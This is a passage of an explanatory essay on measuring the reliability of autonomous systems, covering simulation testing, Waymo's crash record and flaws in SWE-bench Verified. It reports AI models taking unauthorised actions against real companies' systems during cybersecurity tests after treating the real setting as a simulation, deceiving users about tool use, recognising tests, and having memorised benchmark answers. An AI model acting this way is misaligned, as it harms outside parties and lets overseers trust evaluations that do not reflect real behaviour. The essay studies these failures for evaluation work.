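| Weather | Share of simulated runs | Share of real encounters | Weight | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Dry | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 |

The weighted total is 7.2 collisions in 1,000 runs, so the estimated collision rate in real encounters is 0.72%, compared with 2% before weighting. At one encounter per ten million miles, that is about one collision per 1.4 billion miles. The two dry collisions contribute as much to the total as the 18 wet ones, and a third dry collision would raise the estimate by a quarter. Such estimates can change a lot when a few failures have large weights.

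In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used the method to test driving software on a simulated highway. Plain sampling requires about 1/(pε²) runs, where p is now the failure probability and ε is the acceptable relative error. If p is one in ten million and ε is 20%, that is 250 million runs.

To find dangerous events in fewer runs, they trained models of human drivers on video of real highway traffic. They then drew a batch of scenarios, picked out the most dangerous ones (those with the shortest time to collision), shifted the sampling towards similar scenarios, and repeated the process. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The gain is useful, but at best it would reduce 250 million runs to 12.5 million.

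Long tasks are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight of only 1.1, the run has a weight of nearly 14,000 and can outweigh thousands of others combined. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write that existing approaches do not scale to systems that make long series of decisions in environments with many possible states, so they propose an adaptive method. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on one task seems to be such a system.

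### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Errors in the assumed frequencies carry over into the estimated collision rate. In the example, the rate is five times higher if wrong-way vehicles really appear once in two million miles, and it nearly doubles if 30% of the encounters happen in rain instead of 10%. Weighting cannot account for a dangerous scenario that the simulator never produces.

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate the real mix of road conditions and driver behaviour. Their traffic data also came from people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

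A fault in the simulator causes a similar problem. If simulated wet roads have more grip than real ones, the car will stop in time in runs that should have ended in a collision. The estimated collision rate will then be too low, even if a million runs make it very precise.

Sharing one AI model between the parts of a test could hide such a fault. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. This is efficient, but if that model misrepresents how cyclists move, the simulated cyclists could move as the driving software predicts, and the Critic might find nothing wrong. Waymo gives a related warning that, without a robust Critic, the software risks "grading its own homework".

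Engineers have to check a simulator against reality. They can stage an event on a closed track, record the car's speed, braking and sensor readings, and then simulate the same event from the same starting conditions. They can also start the simulator from the first few seconds of a recorded road drive and compare what its traffic does next with what the real traffic did. The check is more convincing if they write down the simulator's predictions before the real drives. UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible.

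Collisions are usually too rare for a direct comparison. If the true collision rate in a staged event is 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 track trials will produce no collision at all. Stopping distances and closest approaches are more useful to compare because every trial yields a measurement. A simulator that predicts braking accurately on dry roads may still be inaccurate on snow.

Waymo has a strong interest in making simulation work, but it doesn't regard simulation as a replacement for testing on real roads. It says that driving without a human in the car reveals situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over".

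### Simulated faults in a database

The closest practice in conventional software is deterministic simulation testing. One of the best-known systems tested this way is FoundationDB, a database used by Apple, Snowflake and other companies. It spreads data over many machines, which have to stay consistent even when some of them crash. The worst bugs in such systems occur only when events coincide, such as a restart just as a late message arrives, and developers often can't reproduce them. According to the paper *FoundationDB*, the developers therefore built a simulator before the database.

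The simulator runs the real database code but replaces everything unpredictable around it, including the network, the disks, the clock and the random number generator. A starting number, the seed, then determines the whole run:

1. The simulator picks a number of machines, a workload and a set of faults at random.
2. It runs all the database servers inside a single process and passes their messages over a simulated network.
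3. During the run, it crashes machines or whole data centres, cuts or delays connections, and corrupts data that a disk had not finished writing.
4. Checks in the code and the workloads look for broken guarantees, such as a transaction that took effect only in part. The simulator can also repair the hardware and check that the database recovers.
5. If a check fails, the developers run the same seed again and get the same failure.

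According to an account of this work quoted by Willison (2024), the developers had "infinity 'tries'" at even the strangest bugs because they could repeat a run. They could add logging and rerun the failure without changing the order of events. The simulator can also skip idle time by moving its clock forward to the next event, so a bug that takes days to develop may appear much sooner.

Other developers have extended the method. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a simulator that checks each copy of a database as well as the database as a whole. According to the software engineering podcast SE Radio, the company Antithesis simulates entire software stacks, including the virtual hardware they run on.

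FoundationDB's simulator is designed to find bugs, and its runs don't give a failure rate because faults occur far more often in them than in a real data centre. Evidence of reliability comes from real use, such as Apple's CloudKit service, which has run FoundationDB for more than 500,000 disk-years without a case of data corruption. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the corruption rate is about one case per 170,000 disk-years, assuming somebody would have noticed any corruption.

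The simulator also has limits. It can't reliably detect slow performance or test other companies' code, and several bugs got through because the operating system guaranteed less than the developers believed. A simulator built on a misunderstanding will repeat it in every run. When a database bug first appeared in real use, the developers almost always began by improving the simulator until it reproduced the bug.

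Teams that build AI agents can use much of this. They can fix the clock, the files and the network responses around a coding agent, and make a tool fail at a chosen moment, as Rabanser and colleagues did in their Princeton study. But an agent's steps can vary between attempts, so running it again with the same seed reproduces its surroundings but may not reproduce its failure.

### Simulated customers and rebuilt company systems

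A simulated workplace for an agent usually needs a copy of the company's systems and someone to make requests. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, simulates an airline and a shop, each with a database, company policies and tools for changing bookings or orders. A second AI model plays the customer, following written instructions. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

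The simulated customers are easier to deal with than human ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 AI models in the same role. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers tended to volunteer all the details at the start, stay polite and put up with the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's messages. More capable models were not consistently more lifelike. Telling one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some of its habits but made it less like them overall.

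The choice of simulated customer affects an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated customer between tests could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

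Seshadri and colleagues also sorted a sample of tasks by how often the agent completed them in five simulated attempts, and then gave the tasks to people. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. These figures are rough, because there were only three tasks at each level and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Still, simulation underestimated success on the first group and overestimated it on the second, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score would not correct the errors.

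The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulated customer can't represent both groups.

The automatic scoring is a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues found that participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A customer may not know that the agent broke a company policy, so human judgments aren't always right. But a team that relies on the automatic score should know how often its own customers would disagree with it.

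Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They caution that their findings may not extend to coding. A simulated customer probably matters less when the agent is given a complete bug report than when it has to ask what the user wants.

### Replaying real work with a new model

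Developers can start from records of real use, known as production traces, instead of inventing customers. They take a recorded conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and let a new model write the next reply. Each trace becomes a task they can repeat with every new version, and the mix of tasks comes from actual use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well simulating deployment predicts a model's behaviour after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the real results.

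When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of ten in 100,000 would be about 15 or seven.

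The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast from the replays was that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. But many of the rates barely changed, and the replays did better than that assumption on most of those that did.

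Williams and colleagues then separated the two sources of error that also affect driving simulators. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the artificial environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

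Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When they asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this help.

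That is strong evidence of realism, at least to an AI judge, but simulated sessions can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though predicting a new model's behaviour is a harder test.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It measured misbehaviour in single replies, but a team choosing an engineering agent mostly wants to know how often the finished work will be correct. There is much less evidence on how well simulated runs predict that.

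### When the model doubts that the setting is real

A driving simulator has to produce realistic sensor data and traffic. A simulation used to test an AI agent must also be convincing to the agent, which can reason about whether its surroundings are real and may act differently if it concludes they aren't. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

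Models can often recognise a test easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 100% of SWE-bench tasks as tests. A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently during one, but the possibility makes a good benchmark result harder to interpret. Replays largely avoid this problem because the conversations came from real users.

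A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real setting as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment had been wrongly connected to the internet.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models had said they believed. The September assessment concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

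Anthropic's researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points and changed what the models could see. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the system was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers showed the original evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

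Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the replays, it continued engaging with the target about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real left this rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was limited to reading. A direct prohibition cut it to zero. Permission affected this model's behaviour more than evidence that the company was real, so a test that varied only the realism of the setting would have missed the main cause.

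Anthropic's testing before release had not predicted any of this. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, because models do much of their training in simulated settings and may tend to assume they are in one.

The researchers later simulated the situation 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run where Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm, it had first stated that the environment was simulated. It was right, so the 33% rate doesn't measure how often it would cause severe harm in a real system that it had mistaken for a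 simulation.

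## What driverless cars' road records show

A road record avoids the main doubt about simulation, because the traffic and the weather are real. But it is hard to count the failures properly and find a fair comparison. Waymo's record is the fullest available. Other American operators have to report their crashes, but they don't regularly publish the miles needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Which miles and crashes count

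Waymo counts only miles without a human driver in the car. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 92.1 million such miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. A car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote worker, so the record measures the software together with that help.

The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those in which another driver hits its car at a red light. It leaves out crashes that didn't involve contact with its car and crashes in which its car was properly parked, because police data on human drivers also leave these out.

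Waymo then sorts the crashes by severity. Its main categories are crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or worse. The last category requires a police report of an incapacitating or fatal injury. Sorting matters because many reported crashes are trivial. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

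### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The human rate comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate is based on crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

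The next adjustment is for location. Waymo reweights the human crash rate, using small map areas, to match where its cars drive. This is reasonable, but the adjustment can be large. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the adjusted human average is 4.8. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would be 64% below the unadjusted average and 79% below the adjusted one.

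Waymo also divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those rates are probably too low.

Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right rate for comparing Waymo's cars with present traffic, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

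### Crash types over 56.7 million miles

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version of the comparison covering miles through January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found statistically significant reductions in all three severity categories. This was the first study of a driverless system with enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about the more serious crashes.

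The study also divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent.

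Driverless cars did not have a significantly higher rate of any of the 11 crash types than human drivers. This is weak reassurance for the rare types, because the comparison could easily have missed a real increase at that mileage.

The newer data contain nearly five times as many miles. These are Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 for the most common types:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
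|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear. These probably have more to do with the drivers behind Waymo's cars than with the cars themselves, since an independent study of earlier data found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle in front.

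### Three serious crashes

Waymo's headline figure is a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. The underlying counts follow from the unrounded reduction of 94.82%. If 55 is 94.82% of the expected number, the expected number is 55 / 0.9482, or 58. Waymo's cars therefore had about three serious crashes. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

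| Outcome | Fewer crashes | Reduction | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |

With only three serious crashes, one more would lower the reduction to 93%. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99% if the human rate is correct. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between 85% and 95%, but not why Waymo had three serious crashes instead of 58.

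The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. They imply that one of the serious crashes happened in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which gives those last three cities reductions of 100%. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 15% chance of having none.

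The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at Waymo's 170-million-mile update and 94% in the update Waymo (2026) published in June, at more than 220 million miles. At the current human rate, both figures also work out to about three serious crashes. The percentage seems to have risen because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding to the count, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes. That is impressive, but some of the improvement may reflect late police reports, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" and doesn't count it as serious when it can't get the report in time for publication.

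### What independent researchers found

The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected reports of crashes involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies from July 2021 to December 2024. The reports covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were real crashes that happened on public roads while no person was driving.

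To account for unreported crashes, they read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, whereas Waymo raised the human rate. They judged that only 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, would or might have been reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

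Their result for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, but they reached it from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The close agreement between 81% and 82% is partly luck, because both of the institute's rates are lower than those in Waymo's analysis, for different reasons. The human rate is lower because the institute's researchers didn't adjust it for unreported crashes or for the streets where Waymo drives. In their San Francisco area, which includes Oakland and other surroundings, the human injury rate is 1.27, against 6.71 in Waymo's analysis. The Waymo rate is lower because they left out many minor injuries, for example when someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

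A deliberately harsh comparison uses Waymo's higher rate for its own cars and the institute's lower rate for human drivers, so it counts Waymo's minor injuries but leaves out human crashes the police didn't know about. It still shows a 55% reduction. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the method, but it is hard to find a reasonable method that eliminates it.

In the study's two-vehicle crashes, driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers hit from behind, though the confidence interval is just wide enough to include no difference.

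*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars with that for human drivers. The method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers. The results fit the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found.

Insurance claims provide a measure that doesn't depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with the company found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, so the newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo's part in the study makes it less independent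 than the institute's.

Some critics accept the crash figures but object to using human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, said in its headline about the IIHS study that the bar set by human drivers is "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car safe. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

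### What the average leaves open

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one. Any confirmed fatal crashes are included in the three serious ones, so the number of fatal crashes could be consistent with a large improvement or with very little.

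The 275-million-mile calculation doesn't settle the matter, because it applies only to a record without deaths.

**New places and roads.** The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has only limited miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Within those limits, the record suggests that performance carries over from city to city. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles, while Waymo's estimate of the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. The reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the estimated human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

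Early results in a new city can make driverless cars look safer or more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo combines the miles driven by every software version. An assessor would count only miles from versions clearly similar to the current one under the strict rule for service history. Waymo says that dividing the record would leave too little data in each part, and that safety researchers commonly group different versions of a technology.

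That argument is weakening as the fleet grows. The cars drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, about as many as in the institute's whole study. At Waymo's average rate, a quarter like that should produce about 34 injury crashes, give or take 11 by chance. Quarterly figures could therefore reveal a rise of a third or more, though not a small one. They still wouldn't be much use for tracking serious crashes, because Waymo would expect fewer than one per quarter.

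A driverless car often has nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved empty cars, and these were less likely to cause an injury. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The equal reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments support this reply. Empty miles matter more when comparing trips. If every mile with a passenger requires an empty one, Waymo's injury rate per passenger mile doubles to 1.34, about 64% below the human rate per mile driven.

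Waymo supplies the mileage data, files the crash reports, chooses which outcomes to feature and publishes the comparison. In June 2025, for example, it changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). There are good reasons for that focus, and figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. Outsiders can also reproduce the calculations from public files.

Outside researchers can't independently check all of the inputs. The IIHS study used mileage figures and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo, and nearly all of the descriptions were partly redacted. The mileage would have to be overstated about threefold to erase the cars' advantage, because they would match the human crash rate only if they had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Missing or incomplete crash reports are a more realistic concern. Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating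 robotaxis, agreed to a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). The institute's researchers want federal rules to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. They also doubt that anyone can keep reading crash descriptions one by one as fleets grow.

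### The school bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove past. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* by St-Pierre (2026).

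Waymo told the US regulator, NHTSA, that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, Reuters (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

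None of this necessarily affects the crash statistics. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record, a website that tracks AI incidents, and a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Even large-scale harm could be obscured by the average. If all 25 violations recorded by the schools had ended in a serious injury, Waymo's cars would have had 28 serious crashes instead of three. That would be a scandal, but still 52% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

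NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after the update, which suggests that it didn't remove the fault. This doesn't show that the cars became more likely to pass a stopped bus, because the fleet was also driving far more miles. To find out, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update, as well as how many they passed.

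In its report on the inquiry, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, Bot Mutiny (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and gives Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and most schools close for the summer.

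Another federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board, is investigating a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In the statistics, a crash like this counts as one injury among 183. Investigators can ask whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school, which a crash rate can't show.

An engineering agent could have the same kind of fault, so a team that sees a low overall failure rate should still test database deletions separately.

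### Miles with a human at the wheel

Waymo leaves supervised miles out of its comparison because a person in the driver's seat can prevent crashes that the software would have had. If the drivers in a supervised fleet prevented 99 of 100 such crashes over a million miles, the fleet's record would show only one.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a way to count some of the failures that operators prevent by taking over. The study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in automated mode with trained operators. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the software had kept control. The total was 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. The only collision in which a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle, after that vehicle cut in and braked, was simulated, so a record of real crashes alone would have contained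 no collisions of that kind.

This method brings back the problems of simulation, but it is still better than treating each takeover as a success.

The institute's data may show the same effect. Among the crashes that people might have reported to the police, the automated car was the striking vehicle in four of the 53 with a human driver on board and 17 of the 105 without one. Human drivers may have prevented some of the crashes their cars were about to cause. The numbers are small, though, and the companies tested in different places.

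Supervised results can also hide differences between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Without safety drivers, Cruise's cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, although each company had driven about a million miles or less.

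Tesla publishes safety figures for owners using its supervised driving software. These owners must watch the road and be ready to take over, so a long average distance between crashes reflects both the software and the owner, and can't be compared with Waymo's driverless rate. Tesla would also have to publish how often owners took over, and how many of those takeovers prevented a crash, before anyone could estimate how the software would perform alone. For a coding agent, the equivalent of a takeover is a maintainer rejecting or repairing a faulty pull request. That pull request should count as a failure by the agent even though no user saw the fault.

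## What benchmark scores show about engineering agents

In a coding benchmark, a program runs a set of tests on the agent's change and records a pass or a fail, without a maintainer reading the change. Developers can grade thousands of changes a day this way, but they are relying on the tests to distinguish good work from bad.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Each pull request fixed a reported problem and added or changed tests. The agent receives the problem report and the project as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the human fix, known as the "gold patch", or the tests that will grade its change.

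A change gets credit only if it passes every test, both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified. An agent that passes 400 of these scores 80%.

One of the 500 comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy has a function called `nthroot_mod` that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a when only the remainder after division by p matters. A user reported that it missed a solution. If a is a multiple of p, its remainder is 0, so x = 0 solves the equation. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, which should have returned 0 and didn't. An attempt at the task might go like this:

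1. The agent receives the user's report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix.
2. It finds the function and adds a check for the case where a is a multiple of p.
3. It runs the user's example, gets 0 and submits the change.
4. The grading program applies the change to the old code and runs the hidden tests.
5. Some of the tests fail, so the agent gets nothing for the task.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task based on a pull request that fixed three problems. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

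Even with perfect tests, the 500 tasks would be a narrow sample of engineering work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, that another 52% would take less than an hour, and that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours.

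An agent that passes 85% of tasks that take less than an hour and 40% of longer ones would score about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, but would pass only about 63% of the tasks in a project where half of them take longer than an hour.

The harness also affects the score. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness.

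### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the cause was the models or the remaining tasks, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 attempts. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

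The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description doesn't mention, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't requested, as in the SymPy example, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

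Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If an agent could not solve any of them honestly, it could honestly score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached. Brand and Denain had earlier put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. OpenAI's figure is more convincing because it comes from a larger sample, with six reviewers per task.

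OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public and AI developers train on public code, so a model's training data may include the gold patch. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the gold patch or exact wording from the task description. Gemini could give details of the patch when shown only a task's identification number.

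Having memorized the real fix especially helps a model on a flawed task, because the fix meets requirements that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter from a later version of Django that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose in six months. This shows why OpenAI stopped treating a gain of a few points as a gain in ability, although it doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise.

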